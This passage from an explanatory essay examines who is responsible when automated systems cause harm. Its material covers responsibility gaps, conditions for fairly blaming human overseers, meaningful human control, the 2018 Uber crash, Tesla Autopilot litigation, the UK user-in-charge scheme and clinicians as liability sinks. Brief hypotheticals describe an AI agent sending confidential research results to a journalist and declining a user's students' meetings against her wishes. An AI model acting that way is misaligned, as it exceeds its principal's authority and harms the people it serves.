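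His challenge is strongest where a machine is safer than the people it replaces. Most of us would accept a vaccine that very rarely causes a serious reaction, even though nobody would be to blame for the reaction. His challenge is weaker where the responsibility gap makes people less careful. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that people who can count on an excuse have less incentive to prevent harm, and a careless vendor that supplies a hundred cities could do a lot of damage.

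Daniel Tigard went further in 2021 and denied that technology creates a responsibility gap. On his view, responsibility covers several practices, such as asking for reasons, expressing resentment and imposing sanctions. These have different conditions, so when one practice has no suitable target, another still may. People can also adapt these practices to new technologies, and Tigard is open to applying some of them to the machines themselves. His argument challenges premise 1, since foresight and control may be necessary for blame but not for every form of responsibility. But having one form doesn't make up for lacking another. Compensating Ines, for example, wouldn't tell her why the city stopped her payments.

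In 2022, Danaher argued that responsibility gaps are sometimes worth accepting because they might ease the burden of tragic choices, in which every option involves a serious moral loss. A doctor who must decide which of two patients gets the last ventilator may suffer for years whatever she decides, and others may blame her for the choice. If a machine decided instead, less of that burden might fall on any person.

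This defence doesn't extend to Ines, because her case had a right answer that somebody could have found. An agency would also be tempted to describe ordinary decisions as tragic to avoid blame. Somebody would still have to decide which choices to hand to a machine, and could be responsible for that decision.

### Taking responsibility, or volunteering to be the scapegoat

Another way to reject premise 1 is to say that people can be responsible for harm without being at fault. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We don't blame the driver, but we would think less of him if he felt no differently than a bystander would. In 2022, Trystan Goetze argued that the designers of autonomous systems have a similar connection to the harm those systems cause, and called it "moral entanglement". The engineers might therefore owe Ines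 an explanation and some effort to put things right, even if they did nothing wrong.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, proposed that a person of sufficiently high standing should volunteer, before any harm occurs, to accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Sparrow's wording leaves some room for this, since he asks that someone "accept responsibility, or be capable of being held responsible" for a killing. The proposal rejects premise 1, because the volunteer would be responsible for killings that she could neither foresee nor control.

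But suppose a general signs the blank cheque and the weapon later kills a family, even though she and everyone else took proper care. If a court punishes her, it punishes someone who did nothing wrong. Her consent doesn't change that, just as a mother doesn't become guilty of her son's crime by confessing to it. The gap in blame remains, even though the public has a culprit. The arrangement could also make things worse, because the people who build and buy weapons would know in advance that someone else would take the punishment.

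Maximilian Kiener rejected this idea of accepting punishment in advance and proposed, also in 2022, that people take on *answerability*. A person can make herself answerable for harm by saying so, before or after it happens, just as she can give consent by saying so. She would then owe the victims an explanation, but she wouldn't deserve punishment as a result.

Baum and colleagues, who include Kiener, argued in 2026 that a person who sets the limits within which an AI agent acts is answerable for what it does, even if she is not at fault, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. They call this "strict moral answerability", and it no longer requires anyone to volunteer. If the research leader's agent sends confidential results to a journalist, she owes her colleagues an account of the instructions she gave it, even if those instructions were sensible.

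Whether someone who takes responsibility closes the responsibility gap or becomes a willing scapegoat depends largely on what she could have done beforehand and what happens to her afterwards. Suppose the city makes its head of benefits answerable for the program, shows him the vendor's test results and lets him refuse to use the program. He can then give Ines a real explanation and prevent the next mistake. If the city instead asks Marta to sign a statement accepting responsibility for every approval, she can do neither. She may also lose her job if she refuses to sign, so it would be hard to call her acceptance voluntary.

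The city could turn even the better arrangement into scapegoating by dismissing the head of benefits whenever the program made a mistake, whether or not he had been careless. Making someone answerable closes the accountability gaps if that person can give an informed explanation. It doesn't close the culpability gap, but we have no reason to try to close it if nobody did anything wrong.

### Are philosophers looking for the gap in the wrong place?

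Shannon Vallor and Tillmann Vierkant argued in 2024 that the focus on control and knowledge is a distraction. Research in cognitive science suggests that people often understand poorly why they act and have less control over their behaviour than they think. If such limits ruled out responsibility, we could hardly hold one another responsible for anything. Vallor and Vierkant favour theories on which holding people responsible is justified partly because it helps them become better agents. Their argument is the most radical attack on premise 1, because it questions the standard that Matthias applies to people as well as to machines.

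They still find a gap, but they say it lies in unequal vulnerability. If Ines confronts Marta, Marta may feel ashamed and try to act differently. The program has nothing at stake, though Ines can lose her home because of its mistakes. This imbalance may also help explain why overseers end up in moral crumple zones, since the overseer is often the only part of the system that a victim can reproach and expect to care. But making Marta more vulnerable wouldn't correct the imbalance between Ines and the people who control the program.

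Many of these disputes involve a question about responsibility that is much older than AI. Oimann and Tollon (2024), in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, argue that researchers often talk past one another because they don't state their assumptions about which comes first, responsibility or our reactions to what people do. On one view, there are facts about who is responsible, and our resentment or gratitude should follow them. On another, which draws on the philosopher P. F. Strawson, those attitudes and the practices around them help determine what responsibility is. Two people could therefore agree on everything that happened to the executive on the 34th floor and still disagree about whether there was a responsibility gap.

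Herman Veluwenkamp proposed in 2025 that philosophers distinguish between responsibility gaps in which nobody is responsible although somebody ought to be, and those in which somebody is responsible but we can't tell who. When Ines complains, the city may not know which kind it faces. Before deciding that nobody is responsible, it would need to see what the vendor tested, what the results were and who received them.

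## When is it fair to blame an overseer?

When the city investigates Ines's case, it may find that the vendor never tested the program on people like her, or that somebody ignored the test results. Neither finding would settle whether Marta deserves blame, because the vendor's negligence wouldn't excuse a careless review.

### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) define effective oversight in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, and their definition also helps to judge when blame is fair. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that an overseer is effective only if she meets four conditions.

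The overseer needs *causal power*, meaning that she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Someone working beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone checking an admissions program may only need to be able to disregard its recommendation. A stop button that doesn't work, or a reject button in an office that ignores rejections, is a "pseudo-option" and doesn't count. An option can be unattractive and still count, such as a stop button that would halt a whole production line.

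The overseer needs *epistemic access*: she must know enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what she could do about it. She also needs *self-control*, the ability to choose any available course of action and follow it through. She can lose self-control through exhaustion or because of the job itself. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles when so little happens that a normal person's mind would wander.

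Finally, the overseer needs *fitting intentions*, which means wanting to reduce the risks while giving due weight to other interests. A racist overseer of an admissions program who overrides its high rankings of people of colour lacks these intentions.

Sterz and colleagues hold that an overseer is morally responsible if she has causal power, access to knowledge and self-control, and that the fourth condition, having the right intentions, also makes her effective. The racist overseer meets only the first three, so he is useless as a safeguard but fully responsible for what he does, and his intentions are the reason to blame him. An overseer who lacks any of the first three has an excuse, but bad intentions are often what makes an overseer blameworthy.

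Read literally, the definition requires the overseer to *have* sufficient knowledge, so a reviewer could escape responsibility by never opening a file. The word "access" suggests a better reading, in which it matters what she could have found out with reasonable effort. This also fits the usual knowledge condition, which covers what a person should have known.

An overseer's intentions depend partly on her employer. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a hiring manager who must correct a program's unfairness and also invite only the best candidates, but who can correct the unfairness only by inviting people who look weaker on paper. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that motivating and satisfying work could encourage better intentions, though it won't stop someone who means harm. An employer who makes the work miserable shares some of the blame for a reviewer's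 indifference, but that indifference doesn't excuse the reviewer the way a broken button would.

### Meaningful human control

The four conditions describe one person, while meaningful human control is a standard for the whole arrangement of people and machines. The phrase comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, in which policy-makers widely accepted the principle without a detailed account of what it meant. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* points out that the word "meaningful" was included because adding a person guarantees little when a system acts faster than she can follow.

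In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two necessary conditions for such control. They drew on a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is her own. The paper extends this idea to processes that include machines.

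Under the *tracking* condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons, so that its behaviour would change if the reasons or facts were different. Engineers usually understand control as a causal link between a controller and a machine. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* contrasts this with tracking, which depends on how closely the machine's behaviour varies with the controller's reasons.

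Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate a failure of tracking with a program that sorted photographs of wolves from those of huskies. It gave the right answers only because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf. The program in Ines's case has a similar fault, since the city wants to stop fraud but the program responds to changes of bank account.

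The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to be able to understand what the system can do and what effects it may have. She must also be able to understand that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects.

A system can meet the tracing condition and fail the tracking condition. Suppose the head of benefits learns that the program penalises people who change banks, but keeps it running because a replacement is six months away. He understands the program and knows he will have to answer for its results, but the program still can't distinguish Ines from a fraudster.

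The reverse is also possible. Suppose a better program stops payments only when there is real evidence of fraud. The vendor's engineers know which rare cases it would get wrong, but assume the city will watch for them. The city's officials know they would have to answer for a mistake, but wrongly believe the program doesn't make any. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a similar split between programmers and commanders who trust a weapon too much, which they say arguably creates a responsibility gap. That seems right only if the officials had no practical way to learn the program's limits. If they could simply have asked the engineers, they were in a position to understand, and the tracing condition is met.

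Meaningful human control doesn't guarantee good conduct. A commander might knowingly use a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war because he wants an unlawful attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that he has meaningful control of the weapon, which makes him clearly culpable.

Meeting the standard doesn't mean the reviewer is to blame, because tracing requires only one suitable person, who may be the head of benefits. A city could therefore have meaningful control of its program while Marta had almost none, and its lawyers couldn't fairly use the city's control to show that the mistake was hers.

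### Fault before the failure

Moral philosophers also use "tracing" to mean following responsibility back in time. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car by the time he crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. If somebody had secretly drugged his tea, that person would be responsible instead.

Van den Hoven applied this idea to pilots. Before a pilot relies on a system that can steer the aircraft away from a collision, he should check whether it will let him do what he ought to do in an emergency. If he could have checked but didn't, and then cannot prevent an accident, he may be responsible because he failed to check. But his check depends on the work of engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and they may be responsible if they did that work badly. Designers also have a duty to make such checks possible.

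Suppose Marta skipped her training. Whether that matters depends on what she would have learned. If the trainer would have shown her how to find evidence against a false match, skipping the session left her unable to catch one. If the session was an hour of slides about which buttons to press, she was still wrong to miss it, but attending wouldn't have saved anyone's home, so her employer can't blame much on her absence. Htin argues that operators need practice with a system's failures, and cites US railway rules that require training on the limits of automated train control.

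Ignoring a warning is often a more serious fault than missing an error without one, because the warning gives the overseer knowledge she would otherwise lack. If reviewers get a memo about the program confusing people with the same name, Marta can no longer claim that she had no reason to check, though she may still be able to claim that she had no time.

The hardest case is a person who accepts a role she knows to be impossible, such as Marta's job with 72 seconds for each case. The argument that nobody forced her to take the job, and that she shouldn't sign for work she can't do, would be a good one against a senior consultant with other offers, but it is much weaker against someone who can't pay next month's rent without the job.

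Fischer and Ravizza treat coercive threats as excuses. Losing a job is usually less serious than the threats they have in mind, so economic pressure will more often reduce blame than remove it. How much it reduces blame depends on what the overseer would lose by refusing the work and how much harm she expects the work to cause.

It also matters who created the pressure. In one thought experiment, a captain threatens to have all his prisoners shot unless a visitor named Jim picks one to be executed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite the philosopher Frances Kamm's view that responsibility leads back to the captain, who set up the choice. A manager who sets a quota he knows is impossible is in some ways like the captain.

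Nobody would die if Marta refused, unlike in Jim's case. But if she resigned, the city would probably give her cases to someone else, and the claimants would be no better off. That weakens the argument for blaming her, though it can't be a complete excuse. If it were, every member of a large group could escape blame for what the group did by pointing out that someone else would have taken their place.

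Marta may also have had options short of resigning, such as telling her manager in writing that nobody can check a case in 72 seconds. Someone who can't afford to quit can often still send an email, unless managers punish people for doing so. The less she stood to lose by objecting, the fairer it is to blame her for staying silent. But if she had no authority to slow the queue or send a case back, it makes no sense to blame her for not doing so.

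### When the overseer writes the rules

Baum and colleagues want the overseer of an AI agent to do much of her work before the agent acts, so if she is at fault, it will often be for something she did or failed to do beforehand.

In their example, the research leader's agent also turns down meetings for her. Each refusal makes sense on its own, because the slot is taken or the topic is minor. But over a week, most of the people it turns away are her students, who tend to ask at short notice. She wouldn't endorse that pattern, but she couldn't have seen it in any single refusal.

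Baum and colleagues hold that she must answer for the pattern, but she can do so without deserving blame. She might have a *justification*, which would show that nothing was wrong, for instance because urgent deadlines really did come first. Or she might have an *excuse*, admitting that the rules should have protected her students' meetings but explaining that she couldn't reasonably have foreseen the problem. If she has neither, it may be fair to blame her.

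She shouldn't be able to use this kind of excuse again once the pattern is visible in the agent's log. If she never reads the log, Baum and colleagues treat that as her failure. If the agent ignores a sound rule she gave it, or the system makes inspection impossible, they treat the failure as the provider's. They also argue that both can be fully answerable for the same harm, so holding the provider more responsible doesn't make her less so.

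This account suits someone who chose the agent and can stop using it. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that an employer's policies may limit the rules the research leader can write, and that she may not have time for inspection. Marta can't choose the city's program or stop using it, so treating her like the research leader would make her answer for precautions that were other people's to take.

### Why hold overseers to account at all?

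Although so much depends on the employer, there may still be a reason to blame overseers sometimes. People who expect to explain their decisions may pay closer attention. Sterz and colleagues hypothesize that this could improve an overseer's knowledge, self-control and intentions, but they also recognize that it could backfire. If a reviewer must file a report whenever she overrides the program, she may leave a bad recommendation alone. An employer could reduce that risk by asking her to explain some of her approvals too.

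Accountability can also protect professional judgment. An engineer who has to answer for a bridge has a strong reason to refuse to sign an unsafe design, and her employer knows why she is refusing. If she didn't have to answer for it, her signature would become a formality and managers would have less reason to give her time to check. This argument assumes that she can refuse, so it supports giving overseers the authority to refuse along with accountability.

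Baum and colleagues argue that the people an overseer was supposed to protect may also demand an answer, even if nobody can reconstruct how the machine reached its decision. That is a good reason for someone to answer to Ines, but it doesn't follow that Marta is the right person.

Blaming the wrong person can do severe harm. Devitt notes that armies often attribute civilian deaths to "bad apples", who meant to do wrong, or "mad apples", who had lost the ability to make sound decisions. She adds "cooked apples", decent people put by an institution in a position where they can't act well. They may suffer *moral injury*, the psychological harm from feeling that their professional conduct has compromised them ethically.

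In Devitt's scheme, a morally injured operator feels too much responsibility and a morally disengaged one feels too little, and she wants militaries to aim for something in between. She cites a 2019 air force study in which about 6 per cent of drone pilots had post-traumatic stress disorder, but stresses that most drone pilots do their jobs without such harm. This is only indirect evidence about AI, since post-traumatic stress differs from moral injury and flying a drone remotely differs from overseeing an AI system.

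How responsible an overseer feels also depends on the design of her job. In the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, people without a meaningful choice saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than people with one. Devitt proposes interviewing operators before a system goes into use to find out at which points in a decision they feel free, capable and responsible. If they feel responsible at a point where they can't act, the organisation can change the job before anyone is hurt.

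Devitt's example of a moral crumple zone is the American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed 42 people. The military punished twelve of the sixteen personnel involved, with penalties that included removal from command and letters of reprimand. Devitt says nobody higher up took responsibility for the combination of people and technology behind the attack. One of the twelve was a general, so the punishment reached beyond the aircrew, but the aid group never learned who in the chain of command was ultimately responsible.

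### Three reviewers

These arguments suggest five questions to ask before blaming an overseer:

1. Did she have an option that would really have prevented or reduced the harm?
2. Did she know that she needed to use it, or could she have found out with reasonable effort?
3. Was she able to pay attention and carry out her decision?
4. If the answer to any of these is no, was that the result of an earlier choice of her own, made with enough knowledge and freedom?
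5. Did she do less than a reasonable person in her position would have done?

It is fair to blame the overseer only if the answer to the last question is yes and she had a real chance to act, either at the time or earlier. How serious her fault was is a separate question.

Suppose three of Marta's colleagues each handle a mistaken recommendation to stop someone's benefits. None of them is to blame for an earlier choice.

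| Reviewer | Could act? | Could know? | Could pay attention and follow through? | Fair to blame for the stopped payment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owen doesn't look | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Priya looks but can't see the fault | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Lena sees the fault but can't stop the system | No | Yes | Yes | No, if she did what she could |

Owen has ten minutes for each case, all the relevant records and full authority to reject the system's recommendation. He approves a mistaken recommendation without opening the file. He didn't know about the mistake, but he would have if he had looked. The city may share the fault if it noticed that he approved everything within seconds and let him carry on, but that doesn't excuse him.

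The verdict would be less clear if Owen had read files carefully for five hours before his attention drifted. Choosing not to look is worse than failing to notice something after hours of monotonous work. People have disagreed about how much that difference reduces the blame on the safety driver in the 2018 Uber crash.

Priya has the same time and authority, and reads every page. The program's score depends on hundreds of small signals, and nothing in the file contradicts it. Htin describes a similar problem with a medical tool that detects tumours from patterns in the pixels that no human can see. Asking a doctor to verify its output would impose an effectively infinite burden, so it would be hard to call the doctor negligent for failing to do so.

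That is right if the only possible check is to examine the data the machine used. But a doctor may be able to order another test, and Priya may be able to phone the claimant. If the rules allowed a call and a reasonable reviewer would have made one, she could have found out, and the table is wrong about her. If she called and nobody answered, it would be unfair to blame her for the stopped payment. She might still be at fault for something narrower, such as signing a form saying she had verified a score when she knew she couldn't.

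Lena recognises that repeated changes of bank account could mean that someone is escaping an abusive partner. She presses "reject", but the button is a pseudo-option that only sends her objection to a supervisor's queue, and the payment stops at midnight before anyone reads it. Whether it is fair to blame her depends on whether she could have done anything else, such as phone the supervisor or tell the claimant how to appeal. If she tried, she did what she could, and attention should turn to the supervisor and to whoever decided that payments would stop by default.

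If Lena stayed silent because nobody ever listened to her, she may deserve some blame for not warning anyone. She would deserve more if a phone call would have stopped the mistake. She is also the one most at risk of moral injury, because she knew what was about to happen. If the software records only her name and the final outcome, she will look like someone who saw the mistake and allowed it. The city could prevent that by recording every rejection, who received it and what they did next.

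## What has happened to people who supervise automated cars?

Each of Marta's three colleagues was either clearly at fault or had a clear excuse. The safety driver in the 2018 Uber crash was partly at fault but also had some excuse, which is one reason people still disagree about her.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel of a Volvo SUV in Tempe, Arizona, while Uber's experimental software drove a test route. The SUV struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The fullest account is the final report of the federal investigation, the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

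### What the car detected

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away. But Uber hadn't designed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it kept losing the evidence that she was moving towards the car's lane.

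| Seconds before impact | Classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Standing still, or driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, then riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; a one-second pause begins |
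| 0.2 | Bicycle | Pause ends; alarm sounds and gradual slowing begins |

Uber had added the pause because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently for nothing. It gave the software time to check the hazard and the driver time to take over, but the car did not alert the driver when the pause began. By the time it ended, hard braking could no longer prevent the collision, and the software was not designed to brake hard just to soften an impact. Vasquez turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

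The Volvo's own emergency braking was off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes weren't designed to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the emergency braking avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her movements and the car hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Uber solved both problems after the crash and left Volvo's braking on.

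### From two people to one

Uber originally put two people in each test car. One watched the road while the other recorded anything unusual on a laptop. In the autumn of 2017 the company gave both jobs to the driver. Uber explained that a new tablet had made recording easier and that the company could now run more cars. Vasquez began training as the second person and switched to working alone on 25 October, less than five months before the crash.

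The second person had also kept watch on the driver. Uber still filmed its drivers, but supervisors rarely looked at the footage unless someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 drivers breaking the ban on phones, sacked nine and retrained the rest. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's footage before the crash.

### What was Vasquez looking at?

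The camera showed Vasquez looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. One look lasted 26.5 seconds. She looked down again about 6 seconds before the impact and up about 1 second before it. Records from a streaming service show that her account was playing a television programme throughout the trip.

She told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and her work phone on the passenger seat, and that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. The tablet's data showed that she had not been using it. Video from before the drive showed her taking a phone out of a backpack and putting it in the console. But her lawyers later said, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023), that the programme was playing on her personal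 phone, on the passenger seat, while she looked at a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone on her right knee.

The camera didn't capture the phone in the console, so the NTSB inferred what she was doing from the direction of her gaze and the streaming records. The inference is strong, although people sometimes leave a programme on and only listen. Even by her lawyers' account, she was looking at a phone instead of the road. Their account would matter more if Uber expected drivers to keep up with those messages while the car was moving, because the company would then have helped cause the distraction.

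### Why only Vasquez faced charges

The Maricopa County prosecutors had worked with Uber before, so they passed the case to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. On 4 March 2019, Yavapai County Attorney Polk (2019) wrote back that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. She returned the case so that Maricopa could consider other charges, and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

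The NTSB adopted its final report on 19 November 2019, more than eight months after Polk's letter, so the report's findings can't be the reason Uber escaped charges, though some accounts say they are. Investigators had revealed before Polk wrote that the car's automatic braking was disabled, as Fortune (2019) noted at the time, so she could have taken that into account. Polk gave no reasons in her letter and didn't mention the unwatched cameras or the removal of the second person.

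Maricopa prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on 27 August 2020, and she pleaded not guilty, CKOM reported. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. The Superior Court of Arizona's *Sentencing Order* (2023) put her on supervised probation for three years, due to end in July 2026, and required her to pay restitution for the victims' economic losses. Her lawyers had asked for six months of unsupervised probation. The court left open whether the offence was a felony or a misdemeanour, and NHPR reported that it could become a misdemeanour if she completed her probation.

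Because of the plea, no jury heard the evidence about her phones or decided how much of the fault was Uber's.

### A negligent driver or a foreseeable lapse?

The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Much supports this view. Uber had trained her for three weeks, including in how to watch for people crossing outside crosswalks. Arizona law forbids drivers to watch television images. *I'm the Operator*, a feature about her republished by the True Story Award, describes her driving out of the garage that night past a poster of a driver looking at a phone, with the words "It Can Wait".

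The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force. It named the Uber driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and lack of protection against inattention only as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's lax oversight of testing.

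That ranking resembles the 1934 Electra verdict, which put the pilot first and the faulty fuel gauge second. The NTSB says it doesn't assign blame, and US law bars its reports from civil trials for damages. But "probable cause" is easy to read as a verdict on who was at fault.

The argument that her lapse was foreseeable comes largely from the same report. It describes her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people watching a reliable machine stop paying close attention. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. The report also finds that Uber's safety culture contributed specifically to her distraction. The French appeal court reasoned similarly about Air France and its pilots. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote separately that the crash was "predictable and avoidable".

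Visual Expert, a website on human factors, argues that the NTSB contradicted itself by explaining how badly people supervise self-driving cars and then naming the supervisor as the cause. The objection is partly right. The estimate of two to four seconds assumes an attentive driver, but someone who has watched the car drive itself safely for weeks may respond more slowly. By the NTSB's figures, a driver who noticed Herzberg only after coming out of the bend before the crash site had 1.9 seconds to start braking at full force. A conscientious supervisor might have missed that deadline, though braking late would still have slowed the car.

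But complacency would explain a wandering mind better than it explains Vasquez's behaviour. She had been on duty in the car for only about 45 minutes, and the NTSB ruled out fatigue. If she was watching the programme, she had chosen to do something that made her job impossible. She could have seen Herzberg and braked, and nothing in the record suggests she was unable to watch the road. She was blameworthy by the same tests as Owen.

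Uber was at fault whichever phone Vasquez was looking at. It knew that drivers used their phones, having just sacked nine of them for it, and it could have kept the second person in the car or watched its own footage, as it did after the crash. Uber settled with Herzberg's family, so Vasquez did not bear all the legal consequences. But she was the only one to answer for the death in the criminal courts, although Uber had more power to prevent it. In that respect she was a liability sponge, even though she deserved some of the blame.

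### Tesla's drivers and a Miami jury

Unlike Vasquez, who was paid to supervise a prototype, Tesla's customers supervise a product they have bought. Tesla's Autopilot was a driver-assistance system that needed constant attention. In December 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light in California and hit another car, killing two people. Prosecutors charged the driver, Kevin Aziz Riad, with vehicular manslaughter in 2022. According to NHPR, this was believed to be the first felony case against someone using a partly automated car. Aziz Riad pleaded no contest, and a judge gave him probation in 2023.

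A civil case over another crash examined the manufacturer's role much more closely. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S equipped with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph, according to Insurance Journal (2026). It hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

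In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and McGee 67 per cent. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the compensation as $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. Those sums are Tesla's share, so the jury must have put the total loss at about $129 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate, so Tesla owes nearly twice the total loss.

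McGee took his eyes off the road because of a phone, and prosecutors alleged that Vasquez had done much the same. The Miami jury could divide the fault, and it held McGee mainly responsible but still made Tesla pay. In Arizona, prosecutors decided separately whether to charge Uber and whether to charge Vasquez. This is partly because civil courts can split damages by percentage, while a criminal court either convicts a defendant or doesn't.

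The car-crash experiments led researchers to fear that juries would be too lenient with manufacturers when a driver had also made a mistake. This jury wasn't, though one verdict is little evidence of how other juries will behave.

A federal appeals court may still change or overturn the verdict. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn it in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. Several groups filed briefs supporting Tesla in July, including the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) objects that the verdict would create a duty to fit safety features that are not standard in the industry. The Chamber still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026.

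Three state attorneys general want the court to throw out the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would reduce the punitive damages only if the court counted Tesla's share of the compensation alone, which would cap them at about $128 million. Three times the total compensation would be more than the jury awarded.

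### Britain's "user-in-charge"

Juries and prosecutors decide who was at fault after a crash, but the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* is meant to settle part of that question before the car goes on the road. A car passes the Act's "self-driving test" if its maker designed or adapted it to travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. The assessment depends on where and in what conditions the car is meant to drive itself, so a car could pass the test for motorways but fail it for city streets.

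Each authorised car must have an authorised self-driving entity, a company that answers for how the car drives. The law firm SHMA notes that a public register will list this company. Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act* explains that the company may be the car's manufacturer.

The person in the driver's seat becomes the "user-in-charge" while the self-driving feature is engaged, provided she is in a position to take control but is not controlling the car. Under the Act, she does not commit an offence arising from the way the car is driven during that time, so she isn't guilty of dangerous or careless driving if it speeds or runs a red light.

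The immunity covers only criminal offences and doesn't determine who pays compensation. It applies to the way the car is driven, which includes its signals and lights but not the driver's condition or qualifications, so a user-in-charge who is drunk or has no licence can still be guilty of an offence. The Act also lists exceptions to the immunity.

Cars that can travel with nobody ready to take the wheel also need a licensed operator to oversee them. That puts the duty of oversight on an organisation, though its staff may do the watching.

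The immunity may not have taken effect yet. The section defining the user-in-charge was not in force when the Act became law in May 2024, and the official online text still marks some provisions as prospective, meaning they have not taken effect or have no start date. Shoosmiths notes that the scheme also needs many detailed regulations. In 2025 the government said it aimed for full implementation in the second half of 2027.

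### When the handover fails

Suppose the Act is fully in force and Hannah is reading a book while her car drives itself along a motorway. It starts to rain heavily, and the car tells her to take over.

If the car hits a van before she has taken control, she is still the user-in-charge, so the immunity covers her unless an exception applies. The entity has to answer for the car's driving.

In a second version, she takes the wheel, but the car is already too close to a line of stopped traffic. She brakes as hard as she can and hits the last car. Although she was driving when they collided, the Act can protect her if the collision resulted from what the car did earlier. She loses that protection if the collision also resulted from her conduct falling below what one could reasonably expect of "a careful and competent driver in the circumstances".

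The word "also" matters in a third version, where Hannah takes the wheel with one hand while putting her book away, and brakes a second late. If the delay contributed to the collision, she can't claim the immunity, even if the car's mistake was larger. Both she and the entity can be at fault for a bad handover.

A court would have to decide what "in the circumstances" includes. A careful driver who has been watching the road knows where the other cars are, while Hannah has had only a few seconds to find out. If the court compares her with that driver, her position could be much like that of the pilots of flight 447, who also took over suddenly in conditions the machine could not handle. It would be fairer to compare her with a careful person who has just looked up from a book, because the law had allowed her to stop watching the road.

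Hannah might also never respond. The Law Commissions, whose 2022 proposals the Act largely follows, recommended that a user-in-charge should regain a driver's legal duties when the warning period ends, whether or not she has taken the wheel. That seems reasonable if she ignored a clear warning that was long enough. It would be harsh if she had fainted, although other defences might then help her. The length of the warning matters a great deal, and regulators will need better evidence for it than Elish and Hwang could find for aviation's three seconds.

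The Act's immunity would not protect Vasquez, or a Tesla driver using Autopilot as McGee did. Under the Act, a car doesn't travel autonomously if someone is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately, which was Vasquez's job. The immunity is for people whose cars don't need watching, so those who have to catch an unreliable system's mistakes are still legally drivers.

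## Do clinicians carry the liability for AI advice?

A doctor who uses AI has no immunity like the one the British scheme would give Hannah while her car drives itself. Under National Health Service (NHS) guidance in England, a healthcare professional must make the final decision and may be legally accountable for it, even when AI supported it. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* that doctors could absorb liability the way a heat sink absorbs unwanted heat.

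In their main example, a program reads a diabetic patient's electronic record and recommends starting insulin. The doctor knows things the program doesn't, such as what the patient wants, but she can only accept the recommendation or replace it with her own decision. She may not know that the program is less accurate for some ethnic groups, and its advice may make her doubt her own judgment. If the treatment goes wrong, she is the one who decided on it. (Tom Lawton, who heads clinical AI at an NHS trust in Bradford, declares a competing interest as "a potential liability sink".)

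### Why a patient would sue the doctor first

The argument concerns English law and is largely practical. Negligence is easier to prove against the doctor than against anyone else because she acts last, which makes the causal link to the injury short. Her employer can also be held vicariously liable, so the patient can claim against someone able to pay damages.

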